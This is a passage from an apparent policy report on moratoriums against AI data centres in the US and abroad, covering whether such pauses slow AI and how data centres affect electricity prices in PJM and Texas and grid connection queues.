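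Many politicians in both parties object that China would not stop. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China" (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). In response, the sponsors propose banning exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws that broad, so the ban would at first cut off most allies as well as rivals. China also makes its own AI chips. The bill cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of a slowdown, but both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too, and the American halt would begin immediately.

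The bill has made little progress. The Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed only one action, the bill's referral to a Senate committee in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has also endorsed a federal moratorium. Both versions of the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

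### How Singapore and Ireland ended their pauses

Singapore has little land and makes nearly all its electricity from imported gas. By 2020, a year into its pause, data centres were using about 7% of that electricity. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but limited new capacity with a quota, much like the one in British Columbia. It held a competition for about 60 MW and in 2023 chose four operators, who received roughly 80 MW between them and had to meet strict efficiency standards. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more.

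Ireland restricted new data centres without passing a moratorium. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the network companies to judge each new data centre by its location, its ability to supply its own power and its willingness to cut its use. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage grid, then in effect stopped accepting new sites around Dublin. Developers who had already signed connection agreements kept building and adding servers. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

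In December 2025 the regulator replaced the Dublin freeze with conditions for the whole country. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand it adds. It must also cover at least 80% of its yearly use with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, though it has several years to get there. These demanding terms are close to the "bring your own generation" rule that PJM's market monitor wants.

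These cases support the administrative argument fairly well, since both governments used the time to write rules. But they took three and four years to do it, and Ireland's data centres kept using more electricity throughout. A pause on new connections does not stop projects that are already under way.

### Maine, New York and Texas

By July 2026, lawmakers in 15 American states had introduced moratorium bills. Long and Webb report that only those in Maine and New York reached a governor, and that neither governor signed the bill.

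Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centres. The bill would have stopped those above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April over a single project. She supported a pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), but wanted an exemption for a development at a former mill in the town of Jay. Most places that try a pause will face the same dispute, because nearly every pause affects somebody who has already spent money.

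New York's legislature voted in June for a one-year pause and a broad environmental study. The pause was supposed to allow time for the study, but the study was due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, at least six months after the pause would have ended. Governor Kathy Hochul instead ordered her own pause on 14 July, stopping new approvals for up to a year while the state writes rules for data centres. This made New York the first state with a pause in force. The order may not delay every developer by a year. A 300 MW project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already on hold because of a backlog at the state's grid operator.

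Oregon has also paused some permits, but the Texas pause caused the most alarm. Governor Greg Abbott had said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 he told regulators and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to stop approving data centre connections until they had audited the projects. Developers had to disclose how much power and water they would use, where it would come from, and what tax breaks and other public money they expected. According to Utility Dive, the order requires regulators to deny any project that does not comply.

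That order covered only the grid, and a developer who builds a gas plant on site doesn't need a grid connection but does need an air permit. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, writing that "Texans must come first", as quoted by Cobler (2026) in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. But in October two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications that staff could read.

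Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article, reports that ten days later his office told the state's environmental agency that the grid operator, ERCOT, had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The agency then began reviewing permits again. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects, which gave it far more information than most regulators have about their queues, but its findings were not due until 10 December. When Abbott defended the permit halt in September, he said the agency would need the audit's information to judge applications. Without waiting for the final report, the agency has already granted an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes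 Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026).

BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost the projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or about 1% of the cost of building such a site. A start-up with borrowed money might not survive the delay, but a large technology company could easily afford the expense.

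The pauses affected other users too. ERCOT postponed its planning study for the first group of large customers under its new connection process. Roughly a tenth of the new power requested in Texas is for something other than data centres, so factories in that group may have had to wait as well. Denmark's halt applied to every kind of applicant. Utility Dive reports lawyers' advice that investors in power plants and lines tied to these projects should reconsider their timetables, which suggests that a pause can delay new supply as well as new demand.

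The pauses differ in how much they leave alone:

| Place | What stops | What carries on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | New data centres | Existing and approved sites | Over since 2022; quotas since then |
| Ireland | New connections around Dublin | Sites with signed agreements | Nationwide conditions since December 2025 |
| Maine | Sites above 20 MW | Smaller sites | Never took effect |
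| New York | New approvals, for up to a year | Existing sites | In force |
| Texas, grid | New data centre connections | Sites already connected | Audit report due 10 December |
| Texas, environment | New air and stormwater permits | Sites that already have permits | Over since November |
| Federal bill | Construction and upgrades, even those under way | Operation of existing sites | No vote |

### Local bans and the November elections

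Towns and counties have acted faster than states. More than 100 American localities passed moratoriums in the year to May 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Some last a few months. Lysander, near Syracuse, voted for a six-month pause after more than 350 residents came to a meeting to oppose a 300 MW project. Oldham County in Kentucky stopped accepting applications indefinitely and dropped a clause that would have protected pending ones. A developer with a 100 MW proposal then gave up on building there. Even the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres and has earned a great deal of tax from the industry, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

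In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that restrictions won in 40 of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict the largest sites, several with more than 70% of the vote. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project, so the results don't measure national opinion, but they do show that opponents can win in both conservative and liberal places.

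The elections for governor may have larger effects. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott and takes office in January, has promised to keep data centre approvals paused in Texas until legislators pass new laws. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have also called for pauses. Ruddock points out that statewide elections are rarely decided by a single issue, and a campaign promise still has to survive the legislature, the courts and the state budget. But if all three governors act, developers will temporarily lose two of the most important American markets.

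### Whether the data centres are built somewhere else

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had well over 1 GW, counting sites that were planned or under construction. Critics of pauses often cite Johor as proof that a pause only moves data centres elsewhere. Moving them can also increase emissions, since generating a MWh emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide at Singapore's gas plants and around 0.7 tonnes on Peninsular Malaysia's grid, which burns a lot of coal.

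The timing makes the case less clear. Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore had lifted its halt, during a worldwide boom in AI. Johor had cheap land and power, and Singapore could never have found room for several gigawatts of data centres. The pause probably sent the first operators over the border, and others followed, but much of this building would have gone to Malaysia anyway. Johor has since become more selective too. Its officials rejected nearly 30% of applications in the first months after they set up a vetting committee in 2024.

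American figures are harder to interpret. Opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025, according to a New York Times article that Troutman Pepper Locke cites. That would be about 5 GW at $30 billion per gigawatt, or more if some announced values exclude the computers. The total combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and it includes projects that developers moved to another county.

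Whether a pause reduces total AI capacity depends on which input is scarcest. If chip factories limit how much capacity the world can add, a company that cannot install its chips in Texas will install them in Ohio or Abu Dhabi, and the pause changes only where the capacity is built. If sites with power are the limit, each refusal leaves some chips uninstalled for a while, and the total falls. The IEA expects shortages of both chips and powered sites, so a large pause would probably relocate some capacity and reduce the total, while a small one would mostly relocate it.

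Developers can also stay where they are and go off-grid. A freeze on grid connections, such as Ireland's or the one Abbott ordered in August, makes on-site gas plants more attractive, and these may expose residents to more noise and air pollution than a grid connection would have. Abbott blocked this option seven weeks later by stopping air permits too. For a pause to hold, a government has to control both grid connections and air permits.

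Defenders reply that relocation is no failure if the aim was to protect one place. A town that votes against a 300 MW data centre gets what it wanted even if the facility opens 50 km away. They add that each new pause leaves developers with fewer places to go. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry about New York was the precedent. Both replies are sound for local harms, although the data centre may move to a town with less money for lawyers. Neither addresses emissions or the pace of AI, which depend on how much is built in total.

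### Whether fewer new sites would slow AI

State and local pauses have probably had almost no effect on the most advanced models. The few companies that train them can choose among many states and countries, and a halt to new approvals would not affect most of the 21 large American sites that Kauf counted as already under construction.

A national freeze that covered work in progress would matter more, because so much of the world's AI hardware is in the United States. In a global sample of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI compiled in 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15%.

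Even so, AI would keep improving without new hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same chips could do what would have taken eight times as many at the start. The largest data centre would normally grow about fivefold over the same period, if it kept doubling every ten months. Together, the two trends would produce a gain of about 42 times. A freeze on hardware would cut that to eight times, which is much slower but still fast.

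The estimate for methods is rough and may be out of date. It also treats the two trends as separate, although researchers need many chips to test new methods. A freeze would therefore probably slow improvements in methods too, and the gain could be well below eight.

Companies would have some room to adapt to a freeze. The world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025, six times what Anthropic expected a single training run to need in 2028. No company owns all of that capacity, which is spread over many sites, but an AI developer could switch chips from serving customers to training. A freeze might then hurt ordinary users first, through higher prices and longer waits, while work continued on the most powerful models, which are some people's main worry.

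Owners can also get around a pause by replacing the chips in existing data centres. Epoch AI has found that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so an owner who refitted a data centre after four years could get nearly four times as much computing from the same power supply. State pauses generally allow this, but the federal bill might not. Its clause on upgrades is vague, and could affect the pace of AI more than its 20 MW threshold.

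A pause could be worthwhile without stopping AI. If supporters are right about the dangers, delaying the next big jump in capability by even a year would help legislators, safety researchers and people whose jobs are at risk. Opponents answer that companies would spend the year saving money and drawing up plans, then build all at once. This is possible, but the supply of transformers, electricians and chips would limit how fast they could build, and companies would have to follow any laws Congress had passed by then.

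A freeze on new data centres is also a blunt way to make AI safer. It would treat a data centre used to read hospital scans the same as one used to train the next frontier model, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Requiring approval before companies train or release the most powerful models would address the danger more directly. The Sanders bill includes such a rule for releases, but only as a condition for ending the halt. Its supporters can say that Congress has had years to pass one without any pressure and has not.

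## Whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills

Ohio's tariff, the White House pledge and the Sanders bill are all based on the concern that new data centres will raise electricity bills. A new data centre can also lower other customers' bills, because much of a power system's cost is fixed and can be spread over more sales. Whether bills rise or fall depends mainly on how much spare capacity the system has and what new capacity costs.

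### Sharing old costs and adding new ones

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1.0 billion a year for power plants and wires, and sells 10 TWh a year. It must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover these costs, with fuel charged separately. A data centre then starts buying 2 TWh a year. If the existing plants and wires can supply it, the utility spreads the same $1.0 billion over 12 TWh, and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to build new plants that cost $400 million a year, it must collect $1.4 billion, and the charge rises to 11.7 cents. The charge stays at 10 cents if the new plants cost $200 million a year, because that is what the data centre pays at the old rate.

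These figures assume that everybody pays the same rate. If the new plant costs $200 million but the data centre has negotiated a rate of 5 cents, it pays only $100 million. The other customers have to cover the remaining $1.1 billion, and their rate rises to 11 cents. A large-load tariff could instead require the data centre to pay the full cost of new plant. Even if that cost were $400 million, everyone else would still pay 10 cents.

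Households do worst if the utility builds the $400 million plant and the data centre never opens. The original customers then pay $1.4 billion for 10 TWh, or 14 cents per kWh.

The example also assumes that the utility owns its plants and charges what they cost. In Texas and much of PJM's region, suppliers buy power in a wholesale market, where every plant selling at the same time and place receives the same price. If a data centre's demand raises that price by 1 cent per kWh, the original customers pay another $100 million a year for their 10 TWh. The extra money goes to the plants' owners, although the existing plants cost no more to run. This can happen even if the data centre pays the full market price for its own power.

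### American prices up to 2024

Data centres may have slightly lowered household electricity bills in the United States between 2015 and 2024. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity reduced the average residential electricity price by about 0.4%. The study covers 48 states over that period, when companies added 21.3 GW of data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mines.

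Simply comparing electricity prices between states could not show whether data centres raise other customers' bills. Developers look for places where they expect power to stay cheap, so data centres would tend to be in states with low prices even if they had no effect on those prices. Developers also prefer utilities that connect them quickly, and those utilities may spend more on their networks and charge more as a result, which could bias the comparison the other way.

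Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrumental variable, something that influences where data centres are built but has no other link to electricity prices. Watten and colleagues chose the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables usually run along the highways, and data centres are often built near the cables, but the planners did not base the routes on electricity prices in 2020. Highways also attracted people and industry, so the analysis controls for each state's population and economic output. It then uses only the part of data centre growth that the 1947 plan predicts, and tests whether prices were lower where that predicted growth was higher.

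The method works well only if the road plan is a good predictor. Economists measure this with the F statistic and usually want it to be at least 10. Here it is 7.8, which makes the road plan a weak instrument and the size of the effect uncertain. A test designed for weak instruments rules out an increase in prices, but the plausible effect of 10% more capacity ranges from a price fall of about 0.1% to one of 1.2%.

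The study claims that data centres cut the average household's rate by 6% from 2019 to 2024, but that figure applies the estimate for the whole decade to those five years. The study's estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and would give a fall of just under 3%. The instrument is also stronger for that period than for the whole decade, with an F statistic of 21.6.

The result depends heavily on using the 1947 highway plan as an instrument. Without it, comparing each state with its own past gave an effect about a tenth of the size, and comparing changes from one year to the next gave an effect of zero. The paper suggests that savings take time to build up, which is plausible because utilities change their rates slowly. But the plan is fixed, so the preferred estimate has to compare states within 16 regions instead of following each state over time. Texas, California, Florida and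 New York each form their own region, so they contribute almost nothing to that comparison. States with many miles of planned highway also tend to be large, with longer power lines and cheaper land, and either could affect electricity prices.

Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which gain from selling more power. That is a good reason to want other researchers to repeat the work, but not a reason to dismiss the result. The authors themselves warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

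Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the utility example. They estimate that the fixed cost of a new gas plant, even at the high prices of the current turbine shortage, is less than 4 cents per kWh. In the middle of the last decade, wholesale power in the Northeast cost around 4 cents, and the average American customer paid about 12 cents for delivered electricity. If additional supply costs the sum of the first two figures, about 8 cents, new customers bring the 12-cent average down.

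Within a state, when businesses bought 10% more electricity, households paid about 1% less for the same amount of electricity, so there is no sign that households generally subsidised business customers. In Virginia, where data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity, residential prices rose by roughly the national average between 2015 and 2024. The steepest increase was in California, which added few data centres for its size and spent heavily on preventing wildfires. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to blame data centres for most of the US price increases before 2025.

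*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, describes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that also linked growing demand to smaller price rises, except in PJM's region. The report cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county's first data centre opened, though only in a subset of counties. A national average can therefore obscure higher costs in a particular area or market.

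### A model of Texas in 2030

Texas has far more data centres planned than running, so past prices are a poor guide to how they will affect bills there. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, using a computer model of the state's main grid. They added 371 announced projects totalling 38.9 GW, assumed they would run at about 90% of capacity, and used the model to find the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and power lines. They repeated this with the weather and ordinary demand of each year from 2019 to 2023.

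Under 2023 conditions, the data centres raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kWh. A home that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more a month. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase. They rise from $26 to $38 per MWh, and households pay the higher price for their own electricity too. The other 32% pays for $32 billion of work on the high-voltage network.

Most tariffs for data centres deal mainly with the smaller of these costs, network upgrades. In the model, the upgrades cost $2.7 billion a year, of which data centres already contribute $820 million. If they contributed nothing, the household increase would be 1.87 cents. If a regulator made them pay the full $2.7 billion, households would save 0.52 cents but would still pay the 1.12 cents that comes through the wholesale market, which is two-thirds of the 1.64-cent increase they face in the model.

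New supply helps more when it is built beside the data centres. In the main case, developers can add gas plants only at existing gas plant sites, so 35% of the announced demand has no new gas plant at the same point on the grid. When the researchers allowed gas plants beside all the data centres, the household increase fell to 0.92 cents, and nearly all of the saving came from lower wholesale prices. This supports the idea behind "bring your own generation", although the calculation leaves out the harm from the plants' emissions.

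The estimate of 1.64 cents changes to anywhere from 1.28 to 2.26 cents with the other years' weather and demand. The treatment of shortages matters even more, because Texas lets prices climb steeply when reserves run low. When Zhou and colleagues used a shortage-pricing rule closer to the real one, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.81 cents with 2023 conditions but between 2.3 and 2.9 cents in the other four years, so the 1.64-cent estimate may well be too low.

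The model may also attribute to data centres an increase that any new demand would cause. If developers build only a quarter of the announced projects, the wholesale part is still 0.67 cents, or 60% of the full effect, because once a grid has used up its surplus, prices have to rise enough to pay for new plants, whether it needs ten or forty. Electric cars or factories could use up the surplus too, but the model adds data centres to past demand and assumes no other growth, so it assigns the whole increase to them.

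The paper presents its results as modelled effects, not a forecast of bills. The model covers only May to October, uses an artificial network that resembles the Texas grid, and assumes that planners know future demand perfectly. Many Texans also have fixed-price contracts, so their suppliers would absorb the increase until the contracts came up for renewal.

### Record prices in PJM's capacity auctions

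In PJM's region, a shortage of generating capacity has already raised customers' bills. PJM must buy enough capacity at auction to meet its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve, and it pays the same price to every plant it accepts in areas without local shortages.

For the year beginning in June 2024, the auction price was $28.92 per MW per day. For the following year it was $269.92, more than nine times as high. Pennsylvania complained to the federal regulator, and the settlement capped prices, according to *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices*, from Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel.

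Prices in PJM's latest auction, held in July, reached the cap of $325 everywhere. The auction bought $16.4 billion of capacity for the year from June 2028, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A similar cap had applied to the previous two auctions. PJM calculated that without the cap, the price would have been $555 in most of the region and $777 around Chicago, and the total would have been $29.7 billion.

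PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more capacity for that extra $13.3 billion, because almost none was left to buy. The cap therefore looks like a very good deal for customers, although the calculation uses offers that sellers made knowing there was a cap. PJM warns that a cap can also discourage investment, which would prolong the shortage.

Even at the capped price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target, after a shortfall of about 6,500 MW in the previous auction. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW. PJM says this does not necessarily mean blackouts, but it will have to operate with "slimmer reserves and greater level of risk". Other customers may therefore get less reliable power as well as higher bills.

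### How much of the cost comes from data centres

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's latest auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, calculated each auction's result with and without data centres in the demand forecast and attributed the difference in cost to them.

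A small change in demand can have a very large effect on the total capacity bill. Suppose plants offer the first 130 GW for $100 per MW per day or less and the next gigawatt for $180. If the grid operator needs 131 GW, it has to pay $180 for all of it. Capacity rises by 0.8% and the bill by 81%. Real auctions have had similar results. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, uses data from PJM's market monitor to show that data centres raised the bill for the year from June 2026 by 82.1% while adding 0.7% to the capacity that PJM bought.

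| Year from June | Price per MW per day | Total | Data centres in forecast | Attributed to data centres | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | – | No estimate | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | 7.9 GW | $9.3bn | $5.4bn |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | 12.0 GW | $7.3bn | $8.8bn |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | 17.1 GW | $6.5bn | $9.9bn |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | 21.5 GW | $6.3bn | $10.1bn |

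The cost attributed to data centres fell by a third while their forecast demand almost tripled, because the cap held the total near $16 billion and other pressures raised what customers would have paid without any data centres. Lahvis and colleagues note that without the cap, data centres would have increased the bill for 2027 by 283% instead of 65.5%.

Without data centres, the bill would still be $5.4 billion for 2025 by the monitor's method, more than twice the total for 2024, and about $10 billion for 2028. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because PJM changed how it rates the reliability of plants and the auction covered more territory. But the very low prices of the early 2020s were probably ending anyway. Monitoring Analytics says data centres did not cause all of the increase, though an opinion piece in RTO Insider, a trade publication, quotes its conclusion that their growth is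 "the primary reason" for the tight supply and high prices.

Data centres pay capacity charges too, so other customers may not bear the whole $6.3 billion. Data centres make up about 13% of PJM's forecast peak demand for 2028. If all of them open and pay the same price as everyone else, they will pay roughly $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay about $14.3 billion instead of $10.1 billion, an increase of around $4.2 billion. Some of them will pay less than this because, according to PJM, suppliers with their own plants or long-term contracts do not face the auction price.

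Many of the data centres in the forecast are new, and some may never open. Monitoring Analytics counts 16.4 GW of the 21.5 GW for 2028 as additions to the data centre demand already included in PJM's forecast. Customers lose if speculative requests have inflated those additions. In the summer of 2025, demand from new large customers exceeded the forecast by 14% around Chicago and by 12% in the area served by Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. But Lahvis and colleagues report that none of the large new demand forecast for three other utilities' areas appeared.

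Capacity is also only part of the cost of wholesale power, which totalled $114.50 per MWh in PJM in the first half of 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that $11.11 of this, or 1.1 cents per kWh, came from the effect of data centres on the capacity auctions. The calculation leaves out what data centres added to the price of energy itself, which accounted for more than half of the year's increase. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that customers are also paying higher energy and transmission costs because of data centres. The 1.1 cents therefore probably understates their full effect on wholesale costs.

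### Data centres or bad rules

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, a newsletter article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that PJM's auction design is the main reason bills rose by about 20%. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimate that errors in it will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells data on power and data centres to investors and companies, and only subscribers can see the method behind the estimate.

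There are also many problems on the supply side. New gas plants that applied to connect to PJM's grid waited an average of 7.4 years for a connection agreement, according to research that Lahvis and colleagues cite. Coal plants offered 3.5 GW less in the latest auction than in the previous one, mostly because of planned closures. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to a surge in data centre demand combined with "global supply chain friction".

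These explanations are compatible with the monitor's figures. Suppose a region has 5 GW more capacity than it needs. Then 5 GW of coal plants close and data centres that use 5 GW open, so the region ends up 5 GW short and the price rises sharply. If only one of these changes had happened, supply would still cover demand and the price would stay low. The monitor's method would therefore attribute the entire increase to whichever change it removed, and the two attributions would add up to twice the actual increase.

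The monitor's calculation is therefore a good estimate of what customers would save if PJM stopped buying capacity for data centres, but a poor way to assign blame for the cost. If PJM's model was wrong, a better one would have reduced the cost of serving the same data centres. A household that wants lower bills can reasonably support both improving the model and ending these purchases.

### Why the studies disagree

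The American study and the monitor's figures describe different periods. The study, by Watten and colleagues, uses data that end in 2024, and the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Until then, most regions had spare plants and wires, as in the version of the utility example where the charge falls to 8.3 cents. PJM no longer has spare capacity, and in the Texas model the announced projects would use up what is available there.

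A comparison between states also tends to miss a cost that they all share. A data centre in Virginia can raise the capacity price in Ohio and New Jersey by as much as in Virginia, and comparing neighbouring states will then show no difference. Watten and colleagues tested for effects across state borders, but the road plan hardly predicts data centres in neighbouring states, so the test could not show much.

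Customers' exposure to market prices also varies. New Jersey's utilities buy their customers' power through PJM's markets, and average bills there rose by 17% to 20% in 2025. Where a utility owns its plants, customers mainly pay what those plants cost. Watten and colleagues accept in their appendix that a large jump in demand in a competitive market can raise the price of all existing power that suppliers have not secured by contract.

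Their study also counts data centres that were already running, whereas the Texas model counts announced ones and PJM's auctions rely on a forecast. A data centre that planners expect but that never opens can only add to costs, because it uses no power and so doesn't help to pay for the system.

Data centres could thus have slightly lowered most Americans' bills before 2025 and still be raising them in PJM now. The evidence for the recent increase is stronger. It comes from offers made in actual auctions, and PJM, its monitor and New Jersey's regulator all agree on the direction of the effect, though not on its size. The evidence for the earlier decrease relies on a weak instrumental variable, and the effect shrinks or disappears under other methods, but it is still enough to reject the claim that data centres always raise other customers' bills.

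The increase in PJM could also grow, because PJM thinks demand from data centres could rise by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Watten and colleagues suggest that, if the shortages are temporary, regulators could protect other customers by delaying new connections until supplies of equipment recover, or by making data centres pay the inflated cost of expanding the grid now. Either would protect those customers better than a promise from data centres to pay for wires alone. A supporter of ranking or a pause would prefer the delay, and a supporter of equal treatment would prefer the charge.

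### The data that would settle it

Official statistics count data centres as commercial or industrial customers, depending on the state, so researchers have to estimate data centres' electricity use from the size of their equipment. Hourly meter readings for each large site would show how much it draws when electricity supply is short, which affects costs far more than its yearly total does. Utilities already have these readings and could publish them in aggregate.

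Regulators would also need to publish what each large customer pays and what the utility has built to serve it. Anyone could then repeat the utility example's calculation for a real place. Many large customers' contracts are currently confidential, so neither a company that says it covers the cost of its service nor a neighbour who doubts it can prove who is right.

Repeating the American study with prices from 2025 onwards would test whether the effect has reversed. Researchers would have to compare whole electricity markets as well as states, or they would again miss the costs that PJM's members share. There are few such markets, so the estimate would remain imprecise for some years.

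PJM's next auction could be a better test of the monitor's calculations. In November 2026 the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. If PJM agreed and the price fell well below the cap, that would strongly support the monitor's calculations. If PJM agreed and the price stayed close to the cap, that would suggest the other causes of the shortage had become large enough to keep bills high by themselves.

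## Whether AI takes grid connections and power equipment from others

A customer who can afford a higher bill may still be unable to connect because the substation is full or the transformer has not arrived. Data centres account for most of the capacity requested in Texas and Britain, but this does not prove that they are delaying other customers. Many of the requests will never lead to a connection, and some of the delays would happen without AI.

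### How one project holds up another

Joining the Texas queue used to take only an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*. The local utility then studied how each project would affect nearby lines, one project at a time. Each study relied on assumptions about the projects ahead in the queue. If planners assumed that a 500 MW data centre would open, the substation might have no capacity left for a factory later in the queue, which then had to wait or pay for an upgrade. If the data centre withdrew, the planners had to repeat the study. A project can therefore delay others even if it is never built.

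In July 2026 Texas began replacing these separate studies with a joint one, called Batch Zero, for projects of 75 MW or more. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by the chief executive of ERCOT, the grid operator, describes the process. A developer needs an existing engineering study, a computer model of how the site responds to grid disturbances, and financial security of $50,000 per MW. ERCOT puts the most mature projects in a "base load" group, which gets all the power it asked for. It studies how much power the grid can give a second group, and leaves the rest for a later round. It also checks a sample of developers, who must produce documents such as equipment orders, land agreements and customer contracts.

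Each project in the study then gets an allocation in megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT sent out provisional classifications on 3 September, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). The final transmission plan is due in autumn 2027, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. A joint study removes much of the advantage of applying first, but a factory that is ready to build must wait for the whole group.

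Britain also has projects that block others. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) says that projects unlikely ever to connect may be holding up important ones. Speculative AI projects may therefore be delaying other AI projects, because the important ones include data centres for the government's AI Growth Zones.

### Queues several times larger than peak demand

In June 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking 474 GW of connection requests from large customers, about 90% of it for data centres. That was five and a half times the state's record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. By the end of July the requests had reached 498 GW. An earlier count of 226 GW was nearly four times the total a year before, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

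Britain's queue of electricity users waiting for a grid connection grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. By comparison, peak demand on a February day in 2026 was 45 GW. Almost all of the growth was on the high-voltage network, where contracted demand rose from 17 GW to 97 GW. On the local networks, which serve homes and most businesses, it rose only from 24 GW to 29 GW. Data centres have requested 73 GW through 315 projects on the high-voltage network, according to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026).

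Even the official counts are unreliable. In response to a freedom of information request in March 2026, NESO put the demand waiting to join the high-voltage network at roughly 20 GW, but warned that the figure could change substantially once it had finished categorising projects (NESO, *Transmission connected demand*, 2026).

Very few of the Texas projects are close to using power. ERCOT (2026) divided the 445.8 GW in its queue in April as follows:

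| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The IEA's central projection is that the world's data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. Developers have asked for about four times that in Texas alone. On that projection, most of these projects can't open by 2030, even if every developer intends to build.

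### How much of the queue is real

Some of the inflation in connection requests comes from companies that apply in several places but intend to build in only one, and some comes from sites that open but draw less power than their owners requested. ERCOT has measured both effects among projects that should already have opened.

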